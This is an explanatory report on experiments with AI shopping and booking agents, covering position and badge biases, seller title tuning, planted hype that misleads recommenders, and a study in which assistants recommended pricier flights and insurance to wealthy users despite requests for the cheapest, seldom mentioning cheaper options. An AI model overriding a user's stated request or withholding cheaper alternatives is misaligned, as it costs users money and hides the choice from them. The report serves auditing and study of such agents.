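Real products usually differ in several ways at once. To separate the effects of these differences, Allouah and colleagues ran a choice experiment, which randomly varies features of the options and records how the agent's choices change. They generated 500 pages for each product category. On every page they shuffled the products' positions, randomly varied prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned three badges: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a warning that only a few were left. A product's position and badges therefore did not depend on its quality.

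They then fitted a conditional logit model, which economists also use for human buyers. It gives each product j on the page a score:

Û(j) = position effect + badge effect + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ rating + β₃ ln(reviews) + θ(j) + ε(j)

This is the agent's score, not the shopper's valuation. The term θ(j) covers whatever stays fixed about a product, such as its brand. The last term, ε(j), is random, and the agent buys the product with the highest total. If the random terms follow a particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution), the chance that the agent buys j has a simple form. Write V(j) for the score without the random term. Then

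P(j) = exp(V(j)) / [exp(V(1)) + … + exp(V(8))]

The odds that an agent buys one product over another depend only on the difference in their scores. Suppose lamps A and B would score the same except that A's rating is 0.1 higher. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rating coefficient β₂ is 4.913, so A's score is 0.49 higher, and when the agent buys one of the two, it buys A 62% of the time. For the same model, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score. If B is in the top row and A is directly below it, B's score is 0.73 higher and A's share of those purchases falls to 32%.

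### What a place on the page is worth

For identical products, the published coefficients give these chances of being bought, rounded to whole percentages. Every figure would be 12.5% if there were no position effect, which is a change in an option's chance of being chosen caused only by its place.

| Place | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
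| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favour products in the top row, but the effect of the column differs between them. The top left corner is by far the best position for a product with GPT-4.1 but a rather poor one with Claude.

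The same coefficients can express a place in money. Suppose a seller moves from the bottom row to the top and multiplies the price by λ. The score stays the same if β₁ ln λ plus the top-row effect equals zero. For Claude Sonnet 4, β₁ is −1.623, so

λ = exp(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.1

The table gives the price change that would offset each feature, as Allouah and colleagues calculate it. For example, a $20 product that moved up a row could cost about $42 and still sell as often.

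| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" badge | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The large figures call for some caution because a doubling in price is near the edge of the range the experiment tested. The random price changes kept about two-thirds of prices between 26% below and 35% above the original.

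They also don't carry over to identical products. If one of eight identical listings is 10% cheaper, the formula gives Claude Sonnet 4 only about a 14% chance of buying it, but in the dominance test the model bought it every time. The agent evidently handles listings that differ only in price quite differently from a page on which price, rating, reviews and brand all vary. The results therefore don't show that Claude Sonnet 4 would pay double for the same lamp one row higher. The risk is greater when products differ in several ways, which is also when the shopper is least able to check the choice.

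### Does the position effect cost the shopper anything?

Allouah and colleagues did not measure what shoppers wanted, but a position effect still implies some loss. Suppose an agent buys lamp A when A is in the top row and lamp B when the two trade places. Unless the shopper has no preference between the lamps, the agent bought the one they like less in one of the two arrangements.

On shuffled pages, the shopper's favourite is in the top row half the time. An agent that makes 60% of its purchases from the top row must therefore miss the favourite at least 10% of the time, whatever the shopper likes. Claude Sonnet 4's top-row share would be 77% for identical products, but then the shopper has no favourite. When the products really differ, the share should be lower, and so should the minimum miss rate. This rate also doesn't measure how much worse off the shopper is after each miss, since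 the second-best lamp may be nearly as good.

In a real shop, the order of products is not random, and an agent that can't tell two products apart might reasonably take it as a hint. The experiment randomized the order, so it may overstate the harm on an honestly ranked page and understate it on a page where sellers have paid for the best places. It is harder to think of a sensible reason for Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy the same product more than twice as often from the third column as from the second.

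### Asking the agent to ignore position

Telling shopping agents to ignore a product's position did not remove the effect. When Allouah and colleagues added "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" to the request, it made no statistically significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the top-row coefficient from 0.659 to 0.420 and halved the penalty on the second column, but the advantage of the third column grew from 0.092 to 0.297.

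So models that always found the one Colgate on the page could not follow an instruction about how to choose. This may be because the listing shows the brand, so the agent can check its choice against the request, but nothing on the page shows whether position influenced that choice.

Telling the agent what matters worked better. When the request also asked it to prioritise price, Claude's price coefficient went from −1.7 to −5.6 and GPT-4.1's from −1.6 to −9.2. Position still affected choices, but a smaller price difference could offset it. Even if Claude's top-row advantage had stayed at 1.224, it would now make up for a price increase of only about 24%, rather than a doubling of the price. The "Overall Pick" badge also had much less effect. Shoppers who care mostly about price can therefore reduce the problem by saying so. For shoppers who want a balance of price and quality, the same instruction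 would replace one distortion with another, because it also made the models give less weight to ratings.

Order also mattered when the agent received no screenshot, only a list of product data like one a shop's software might send directly to an agent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item on the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. In the click logs discussed earlier, low results got few clicks partly because people never saw them, but here the agent had the full text of all eight listings. The experiment does not show why order mattered. The models might have learned from web text that lists put the best item first, but that would not explain Gemini's choices.

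A shopping agent could average out the effect of listing order by repeating each choice with the options shuffled before it buys. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* describes a test of 29 models that presented each choice between hotel-style listings twice, swapping the options the second time, so that a pure preference for one slot cancels in the pooled data. In the example of the two lamps, Claude Sonnet 4 buys the better-rated lamp A 32% of the time when it is in the lower row and 85% when it is in the upper one. Over many shuffles, it would choose A an average of 59% of the time, so A would win a majority vote. Repeating the choice without shuffling would not correct the bias, as the first section explained. Shuffling takes extra time and computing, and it does not correct for badges or brands, which move with the product.

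### Badges and advertisements

The shop's endorsement made agents much more likely to buy a product. If an agent would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised that to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers assigned the badge at random, so it was unrelated to quality, and agents that followed it sometimes passed over a better product. Outside the experiment the badge might be informative, because a shop knows things that a listing doesn't show, such as how many buyers return the product. The experiment shows only that agents strongly favour products the shop endorses. Whether this harms shoppers depends on how the shop awards the badge.

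The "Sponsored" label had the opposite effect, lowering the same product's share from 10% to 8.9% with Claude, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini. But an advertiser usually pays for a better place on the page, not for the label, so this result doesn't show that the agents protect users from advertising. If a product in the bottom row sells 10% of the time and an advertisement moves it to the top row with a "Sponsored" label, the combined coefficients imply a share of about 25% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini. The advertiser would therefore gain with all three models, though only slightly with Gemini. Allouah and colleagues likewise warn that their result does not mean advertising would hurt a seller.

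The warning that only a few items were left, a common way to hurry people, had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini less likely to buy.

### What changes when the model changes

While the team was writing up its results, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the same catalogue and request, the most frequently bought office lamp changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the most frequently bought toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The market share of a Kenmore washing machine fell by 25.6 percentage points.

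The new version also favored the top row, while the old version had almost no preference between rows. For identical products, the old version's coefficient implies that 48% of purchases came from the top row, and the new version's implies 64%.

When Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiments in late September 2025, they found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had increased by a statistically significant amount since early August, although the model's name had not changed. The other two models showed no significant drift. A measurement of an agent's bias can therefore become outdated within weeks, and a shopper whose agent picks a different lamp this month may have no way of knowing that the software changed and the lamps did not.

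In a poster also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name three later models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and report effects in the same directions as before: position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large benefit from the shop's endorsement. This suggests that the effects persisted in later models, but it doesn't show whether they grew or shrank.

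### The same product with a new title

If agents weigh things that shoppers don't care about, sellers can adjust those things. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and had GPT-4.1 act as the seller's assistant. It received a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products in 200 earlier runs. It then suggested a new title, having been told not to invent features or stuff in keywords. The researchers changed the title and repeated the 200 runs with the same shuffles.

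The new title raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1, with standard errors of about 1.3 to 1.4. But it made no significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and buyer. In the other six, the gains ranged from 9 to 24 points.

In the mousepad category, for example, the product given a new title was a leather-look desk pad by a brand called Aothia. The new title was shorter, moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer to the front, and added the word "Large", although the dimensions stayed the same. GPT-4.1 then bought the pad 21.8 percentage points more often. The increase was 5.3 points for Claude and 2.0 points for Gemini, though the Gemini increase was not statistically significant.

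The new title may have helped GPT-4.1 choose better for the shopper, even though the pad itself had not changed. A clear title can help a buyer, human or AI, and the old one confusingly called the same object a protector, a mat, a blotter and a pad, so GPT-4.1 may have been undervaluing it before. The purchases before and after can't both have been right for a shopper with a definite preference, but the experiment gives no way to tell which were wrong. The uneven results across buyers do suggest that a seller could write a title to suit one particular model, which is different from writing clearly.

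### Hype planted on a worse product

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, come closer to measuring a loss, because their test fixes in advance which product is right. In the shopping part, each request lists several requirements, such as a brand, a material and a colour. One product meets all of them, and each of the others misses exactly one. The researchers then change how one of the worse products is presented. They might add a flash sale, claim that over 10,000 people bought it last month, attribute it to an invented top brand, pad out the description or move it to the first or last place.

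Tang's team compares an agent's choices before and after the addition to count how often it draws the agent away from the right product. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and some smaller models, and report that the additions often led agents to the wrong product even though the agents could reason well enough to find the right one. ACES left out models that reason at length, but DeepSeek-R1 is such a model, so longer reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. Neither Tang's team nor Allouah's tested a model released in 2026.

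Two features of the test make failure more likely than in ordinary shopping. First, Tang and colleagues deliberately made the best product only slightly better than the rest, so that an obvious difference in quality wouldn't hide the bias. Second, some of the added claims would be relevant if they were true. A shopper who asked for a blue cotton shirt might accept a blue linen one at 90% off. Tang and colleagues assume that such claims leave a product's value unchanged, which is fair for an irrelevant pledge to save polar bears but more doubtful for a discount. The claims are also false, so when an agent believes them, its mistake is partly the result of fraud. The test shows that agents are easy to mislead, but it is weaker evidence of how often they choose badly when nobody is trying to mislead them.

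*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* varies prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop. It calls agents "strongly biased choosers" because their decisions shift substantially in response. That label covers both biases and responses a shopper would want. An agent ought to respond to a lower price, and its response to a nudge is a bias only if the nudge carries no useful information.

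### Would the shopper have done better alone?

People also respond to position. Allouah and colleagues cite experiments in which the ranking of results changed what people looked at and bought, and other work in which product badges shifted demand. The coefficients for their agents imply that a 1% higher price reduces sales of a product with a small market share by 1.6% to 2.2%, roughly what researchers have found for human shoppers and individual brands. A shopper who would have taken the first decent stapler on the page loses nothing by delegating to an agent that does the same, and saves a few minutes.

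The comparison is loose because no human shoppers took part in the ACES experiments. However, the three models differ so much from one another that at most one could closely match the average person, and Allouah and colleagues expect that most or all of them don't.

A person who stops at the top row saves the effort of reading further, but the agents saved the shopper no time by favouring that row, because they had already received all eight listings and had been asked to examine every one. For a fair comparison, researchers would ask each person what they want from a stapler, then give people and agents the same shuffled pages and measure the time spent as well as the money.

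## Why can an assistant that knows more about its user serve that user worse?

The shopping agents in Allouah and colleagues' experiments knew nothing about the people they bought for, so they had to guess what a typical person would like. An assistant that can read its user's email and personal profile should guess better. If its goals matched the user's exactly, extra information could never hurt on average, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. But an assistant with a faulty score may use what it learns in ways the user would object to.

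Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest ticket, so that only the price matters and U = −price. The assistant also gives business class a bonus c for comfort, and sets c according to how rich the traveller seems:

Û(economy) = −price

Û(business) = −price + c

The assistant picks business class whenever c is above $510 if it is offered the $91 economy seat and the $601 business seat from the first section's example. An assistant that knows nothing about the traveller might set c at $200 and pick the economy seat. If it then reads a tax document and raises c to $600, it picks business class, and the traveller loses $510 by the standard of the request.

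In *Et Tu, Brute?*, a September 2026 preprint, Priyanshu and colleagues from Cisco Foundation AI and Carnegie Mellon University tested whether real models do something similar. The principal in all their experiments is the user who asks for a recommendation.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in five traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each trait had a high and a low version, and every combination occurred once (2⁵ = 32). Sixteen users were therefore wealthy and sixteen were poor, and the other four traits were balanced within each group, so half of the wealthy users worked shifts and half attended board meetings.

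The assistants chose from fixed lists of 200 options each: flights from Denver to Chicago at $91 to $883, health insurance plans in Colorado at $85 to $1,350 a month, and doctoral programmes in computer science at a net annual cost of −$20,000 (the student receives money) to $61,000. Each option had the same price for every user, so any difference in price came from the assistant picking different items.

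Users made one of four requests. For flights, they asked for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200. Each request opened with one of five remarks that gave no hint of the user's wealth, such as that they were planning ahead for next year.

The researchers also varied what the assistant could find out, in 14 ways:

- In one condition it learned nothing about the user, which gave a baseline.
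- In another, its instructions contained the whole profile.
- In six, it could look up the profile trait by trait, either in full or with one of the five traits blocked.
- In the remaining six, it had an inbox of ten emails, two for each trait, and could open all of them or at most 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

Without the baseline, there are 13 models × 3 lists × 32 users × 20 wordings × 13 access conditions = 324,480 trials. The baseline brings the total to about 325,000.

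The assistant had to search the list before it answered, but it was free to leave the profile and the emails alone. It returned five recommendations, and the researchers recorded their average price. They then computed

discrimination gap = mean price recommended to the 16 wealthy users − mean price recommended to the 16 poor users

A gap does not measure delegation loss. An assistant that recommended $600 flights to everyone who asked for the cheapest would have a gap of zero even though all of its users would lose. An assistant with a large gap might be giving both groups what they want.

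### How large the gaps were

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The table shows the price gaps when assistants could look up a user's full profile. Rows are ordered by the standardised gap, which is the gap divided by the typical spread of prices between users, averaged over the lists. The researchers left out five results because too many recommendations named items or prices that did not exist.

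| Model | Standardised gap | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | $177 | $217 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.57 | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.56 | $145 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.53 | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.52 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
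| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.44 | $112 | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.34 | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.26 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.16 | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.03 | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

Better models did not have smaller gaps. Among the GPT-5 models, the flight gap grew with model size, from $13 to $74 to $107, although the gap for the later GPT-5.5 was slightly smaller, at $92.

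The two models with almost no flight gap seem to have avoided one for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials, so it often had nothing to act on. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of trials but barely used them when it chose flights. By comparison, Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% and had a gap of $138. Priyanshu and colleagues take GPT-5-nano as evidence that an assistant can read such information without basing its choices on it. But their own results weaken this example, because GPT-5-nano's gap rose to $64 on flights and $128 a month on insurance when the profile was already in its instructions and it had nothing to look up.

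### Most of the movement is upwards

A $100 gap between wealthy and poor users could mean that wealthy users see more expensive flights than an anonymous user would, that poor users see cheaper ones, or some of both. Comparing each group with the anonymous baseline shows which. Private information raised the average price of flights recommended to wealthy users by $85 and lowered it by $51 for poor users. For insurance, it raised the price by $172 a month for wealthy users and lowered it by only $14 for poor users.

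A few options on each list are very expensive, so prices have more room to rise than to fall, and that alone could produce a lopsided result. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using each option's rank among the 200 instead of its price, and the imbalance grew. Wealthy users accounted for about 70% of the total movement in flights and 96% in insurance. When users stated no price preference, recommendations to the wealthy rose by 35.9 percentile points and those to the poor fell by 2.4, though the 2.4-point fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

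So the assistants treated a stranger who wanted a flight or an insurance plan much as they treated a poor person. Giving the assistant access to their inbox therefore changed the service rich users got but made little difference for poor users. Doctoral programmes were an exception, with recommendations falling slightly for both groups and more for the poor. The baseline rests on only 182 to 214 trials per list, so the split between upward and downward movement is less certain than the gap between rich and poor users.

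### When is a higher price a failure?

An expensive recommendation may suit a wealthy user who says only "find me a flight", since people with more money tend to pay for comfort. Priyanshu and colleagues could not measure satisfaction because their users were invented.

The case for matching price to wealth is weaker in insurance. The assistants gave richer users plans with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does) and wider cover. But poorer users have at least as much reason to want a low deductible, because someone living from one pay cheque to the next may not be able to absorb a $5,000 bill that someone with large savings could. An assistant that goes by what rich people buy may therefore give poorer users too little protection.

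Priyanshu and colleagues also object to the use of the information itself. Under the privacy theory of contextual integrity, information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. They argue that it is a breach for an assistant to use an email about a pension to pick flights, even if the user ends up better off, because the email was not sent for that purpose.

When the user asks for the cheapest flight, there is little left to dispute about taste. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. Both groups had the same list of flights, so it could have recommended the $128 selection to the wealthy users too. By the standard of the request, the wealthy users therefore lost at least $208 a flight on average, and more if the poor users' selection was not the cheapest either.

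GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did far better on this request, with gaps of $21 and $20. So although Opus had the largest average gap overall, it was not the model that most clearly disobeyed its users. Most of its gap must have come from requests that left the price open or asked for comfort, where it is hard to say who was worse off.

Users would have had trouble noticing this. When wealthy users asked for the cheapest option and assistants recommended a more expensive one, the assistants rarely said that they had weighed price against anything else, and usually didn't mention that a cheaper option existed.

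### Why a number works better than a word

A price limit such as "under $200" brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an assistant with an impression of its user interprets "cheapest" as the cheapest option that user would be comfortable with. A specific number leaves less room for that interpretation. A human assistant who books travel for a chief executive might interpret "cheapest" the same way, and might be right to do so.

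Some of the improvement comes from the narrower price range. The flights ran from $91 to $883, so without a limit two lists of recommendations could differ by hundreds of dollars. If the assistant respects a $200 limit, they can differ by at most $109, however much weight it puts on wealth. A limit is also easier to follow than "cheapest", because the assistant can check each flight separately instead of comparing it with the whole list.

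For the same reason, a price limit is crude. It allows a $199 ticket even when a $91 one is available, and the traveller has to know roughly what a fair price is before setting it.

Precise wording helped in a different experiment that involved no personal data. According to Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, Wadi and Ma of McGill University had eight models choose between coffees and sometimes charged them a simulated $10 for each product detail they looked up. With a vague goal, the charge cut the share of sessions in which models found the lowest unit price from 89% to 29%. When the goal named the lowest price per weight, the share fell only from 94% to 83%.

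### Two emails can reveal more than ten

When assistants could use the inbox but not the profile, the gap was on average about a third of its full-profile size. It vanished when they could see subject lines but not open any emails, as expected, because rich and poor users had identical subject lines. For the three models studied most closely, the gap was largest after two emails. The table gives their flight gaps.

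| Emails the assistant could open | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$2 | −$1 | $1 |
| 2 | $248 | $175 | $68 |
| 4 | $122 | $129 | $53 |
| 6 | $111 | $112 | $37 |
| 8 | $67 | $83 | $17 |
| 10 | $59 | $91 | $23 |

When Gemini could open only two emails, it opened the two about money first in 97% of trials. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that later emails dilute the strong signal from these two. The pattern doesn't always hold. Qwen3.5-35B's flight gap was about the same with two emails as with ten, and Opus's insurance gap was largest with four.

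### Why hiding one trait can backfire

Blocking parts of the profile also gave an odd result. These are the flight gaps averaged over all 13 models:

| Hidden trait | Average flight gap |
|---|---|
| None | $118 |
| Finances | $2 |
| Employment | $141 |
| Life events | $126 |
| Neighbourhood | $125 |
| Health | $112 |

Hiding the user's job made the flight gap larger for 12 of the 13 models. The largest increase that the paper singles out is 40%, for GPT-5.5 on insurance. Its text puts the resulting gap at $151, but its table of insurance results gives $171, and only $171 is 40% more than the original $122. The text also says that hiding the neighbourhood had the same effect, whereas the table has a rise of only 7%, to $131. (A news report, The News' *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*, attributes the 40% to GPT-5, whose gap in fact rose by 10%.)

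An assistant would produce both the email result and the blocking result if it treated every trait it could see as a clue to wealth, scored each clue +1 or −1, and took the average. The emails make this plausible, because nearly all of them hint at money. One health email, for instance, mentions either a platinum insurance plan with concierge care or Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Among the 16 users with wealthy finances, half have the high version of each of the other four traits and half have the low version, so those traits average zero.

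| What the assistant sees | Average for wealthy users | Average for poor users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances only | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| All five traits | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| All but employment | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| All but finances | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows correspond to two emails and a full inbox. The rule predicts that the gap with a full inbox will be a fifth of the gap with two emails, and for Opus it was about a quarter. The third row predicts that hiding one of the other traits will raise the gap by 25%. Hiding employment raised the average flight gap by 20%, but hiding neighbourhood or life events raised it by only 6% or 7%, and hiding health lowered it. The assistants evidently did not give all traits the same weight.

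The last row matters most for anyone hoping to protect themselves with privacy settings. In this experiment, the gap had to disappear when finances were hidden, whatever the assistant did with the remaining traits, because the researchers had spread those traits evenly over rich and poor users. The result confirms that financial information caused the gap, but it doesn't show that blocking access to a bank account would protect a real person, because real traits are correlated. If all five of a user's traits point to wealth, the average is +1 whether finances are visible or hidden.

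Priyanshu and colleagues likewise warn that an assistant can rebuild a hidden trait from related ones, and they want limits on what assistants infer as well as on what they can read. But neither of their main tests isolates this reconstruction. The blocking test can't detect it, for the reason just given, and the emails about money indicated wealth or poverty fairly directly. One tax message mentioned capital gains of $847,000, and its counterpart mentioned an income of $31,400. A more informative test would hide finances and compare users whose other four traits all suggest wealth with users whose other four all suggest poverty.

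### Where the habit might come from

The study does not identify a cause. Models may learn from text what rich and poor people buy, and base their recommendations on that. *Et Tu, Brute?* contains some indirect support for this explanation. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models gave expensive recommendations to largely the same users, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95, although different companies trained them. Training on similar web text could explain this, but so could similar training methods or the fact that richer people can afford more.

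Models also make such inferences in ordinary conversation. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) calls it implicit personalisation when a model infers a user's background from details of the prompt and adjusts its answer, often without the user knowing. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Llama models tended to mention "high-end options" to users of high social status and "budget-friendly" ones to users of low status. This would explain why an assistant fills in preferences the user hasn't stated, but not why it overrides stated ones.

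Training that rewards personalisation could explain the override. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared answers produced with and without access to a user's stored memories. Its 87 participants supplied their own ChatGPT questions and personal details, then judged pairs of answers from recent models. When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of pairs and the one without in 41.9%. When it was instructed to use them wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

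Automatic evaluators, which developers commonly use in place of human raters, favoured the answers with memories much more often than the participants did. An assistant trained on their scores would learn to personalise more than its users want, by the same process that turns a slight preference for flattery into a habit. But nobody has shown that the 13 models in the flight experiment were trained this way. The human judgments were also rather unstable. People who repeated the task three days later chose the same side only 68% of the time, and the researchers had picked pairs in which the memories made a large difference.

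Assistants may also overuse personal information because it is there. In *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for excessive personalisation, systems retrieved memories even when they were irrelevant to the question, and the models then paid disproportionate attention to them. In the flight experiment, six of the 13 models looked up the user's finances in every full-profile trial, though the task did not require it. Priyanshu and colleagues link this to training that teaches agents to use whatever tools they have.

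None of these explanations assumes that anyone wants richer users to pay more. Wealth also seems to matter when an operator does want to sell more expensive tickets. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied assistants whose operators earn money from advertising. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* reports that the assistants were instructed to favour sponsoring airlines, and that they recommended the more expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the rest. The blog objects that richer travellers may prefer the more expensive airline, which is the same ambiguity as in the neutral flight requests. The operator caused the bias toward sponsored flights, but the assistants' impressions of users' wealth affected which users were steered to those flights more often.

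### Which should win, the profile or the request?

An assistant that never used personal information would be of little use, so researchers have started to test whether models use it only when appropriate. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts the right response to a stored preference into three types: ignore it, let it support the task, or let it dominate. An assistant might reasonably let a user's wealth support the choice when they ask for any flight, but should ignore it when they ask for the cheapest. *Beyond Preference Following* (2026) likewise separates successful use of a profile from harmful override of a request and from leakage of irrelevant details. Gemini's $336 flights are a harmful override under that scheme, but a benchmark that only rewarded use of the profile would count them as a success.

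*BenchPreS* (2026) has models write messages to other people on the user's behalf, where a preference that suits a private chat may be out of place. One version of its prompt tells the model to suppress any stored preference that would violate the task's norms. Priyanshu and colleagues did not try a comparable instruction against profiling, so we don't know whether one would have closed the gap. Allouah and colleagues' attempt to have agents ignore position is not encouraging, though wealth may be easier to set aside because the model can identify the email it is using.

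In Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*, Mireshghallah, who co-wrote *Et Tu, Brute?*, argues that access to a user's inbox should not let an assistant override the user's spending priorities. The strongest objection is that people speak loosely when they make requests. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight may be annoyed to land at midnight after two changes. But an assistant that suspects this can offer the $91 ticket and mention the alternative, which takes the user a few seconds to consider.

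### How far the results reach

The experiment used invented people, invented inboxes and a single route. Its users were either very rich or poor, so gaps among ordinary customers are likely to be smaller. Each trial was a single request, so users could not reply, and the study did not cover memory built up over many conversations. The assistants also ran in the researchers' own software. The News, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI said the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, and that Anthropic and Google did not respond. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

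OpenAI's objection is fair up to a point, but consumer products are moving towards the arrangement in the experiment. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* describes a feature that lets OpenAI's personal agents complete purchases with the user's card. It is so far open to a limited number of American subscribers. Users can review the item and total cost before they approve a payment, and OpenAI plans to let them set spending limits. The flight experiment suggests that the limits would help more than the review, because the review screen would show a traveller the $336 ticket but not the $91 one.

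## How can a user or auditor detect the divergence from outside?

A traveller who gets a single recommendation for a $336 flight can't tell whether the assistant passed over a cheaper one. But a user, journalist or consumer group can often find out without inspecting the software, by sending the request hundreds of times and changing one detail at a time. In this section, the principal is the user for whom the assistant chooses, unless stated otherwise.

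### Step 1: write down the right answer

An auditor needs to set the standard for judging answers before running the test, because an auditor who reads the answers first will nearly always find something odd in them. The standard is easiest to set when the request contains it, as "the cheapest" does. Even then, the auditor must decide whether "cheapest" takes delivery charges and subscription terms into account. Market Business News points out that a price comparison can mislead if it omits either.

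The auditor should also decide how to score ties, refusals, questions back to the user and products that don't exist. Priyanshu and colleagues left out a result if fewer than half of the completed trials passed a check against the product list, and they warn that the trials that passed may be a biased sample. An invented flight is a failed answer for the user, so an audit should leave invented flights out of the price averages and report them separately.

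A test described in Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* shows how much an audit's result depends on the standard used to judge the agent's choices. Its author sent nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 6,156 simulated trips to buy Christmas presents. On about half of the trips, one of the ten listings was a fake, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price at most a quarter of any other listing's. The fake scented candle, for example, cost $6, while real ones cost $24 to $40. The models bought the fake 37% of the time.

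The fake beat every other listing on price and rating. An auditor who counted the cheapest and best-rated item as correct would score purchases of the fake as successes, while the author scored them as failures. The author's rule suits a shopper who wants to avoid being cheated, but an agent that passed a strict test of price and rating would fail the author's test.

### Step 2: give the agent choices with one correct answer

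In the simplest tests, the agent chooses from a set where one option is better in some respect and otherwise identical to the rest, or where only one fits a stated budget. ACES, a mock shop, used both kinds of test. The auditor doesn't need a model of the user's tastes, and any wrong choice counts against the agent.

An agent that makes no mistakes in an audit may still fail some of the time. If its true failure rate is f, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. Allouah and colleagues ran 50 trials for each instruction and product category, so an agent with no failures in one of those sets could still fail up to about 6% of the time. To lower that limit to 1%, an auditor needs about 300 trials without a failure.

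When the agent fails, the auditor should record which wrong option it chose. If it makes 70 mistakes in a test with seven wrong options, ten mistakes on each would look like noise, but 45 on one brand would look like bias.

Running both an easy and a hard version of a test also helps. The agents that Allouah and colleagues tested made fewer mistakes when all the prices on the page varied than when seven were identical and one was slightly lower. A page of near-duplicates is good for exposing an error but may exaggerate how often it occurs in an ordinary shop.

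### Step 3: shuffle what should not matter

To test for a position effect, the auditor can show eight identical products and count how often each slot wins. In 400 trials, an agent without a position effect should choose each slot about 50 times. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation around that number, is

√(400 × 1/8 × 7/8) ≈ 6.6

A slot with 90 wins is (90 − 50) / 6.6 ≈ 6 standard errors above the expected number, so chance is not a credible explanation. A slot with 64 wins is weaker evidence of bias because it is just over two standard errors above the expected number. An unbiased agent will produce a deviation that large in any given slot about one time in 20, and in at least one of the eight slots in roughly a third of tests.

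Small effects are easy to miss. A slot whose true chance of winning is 15% instead of 12.5% averages 60 wins in 400 trials, and most tests of that size would not detect the difference. The auditor would need about 1,440 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

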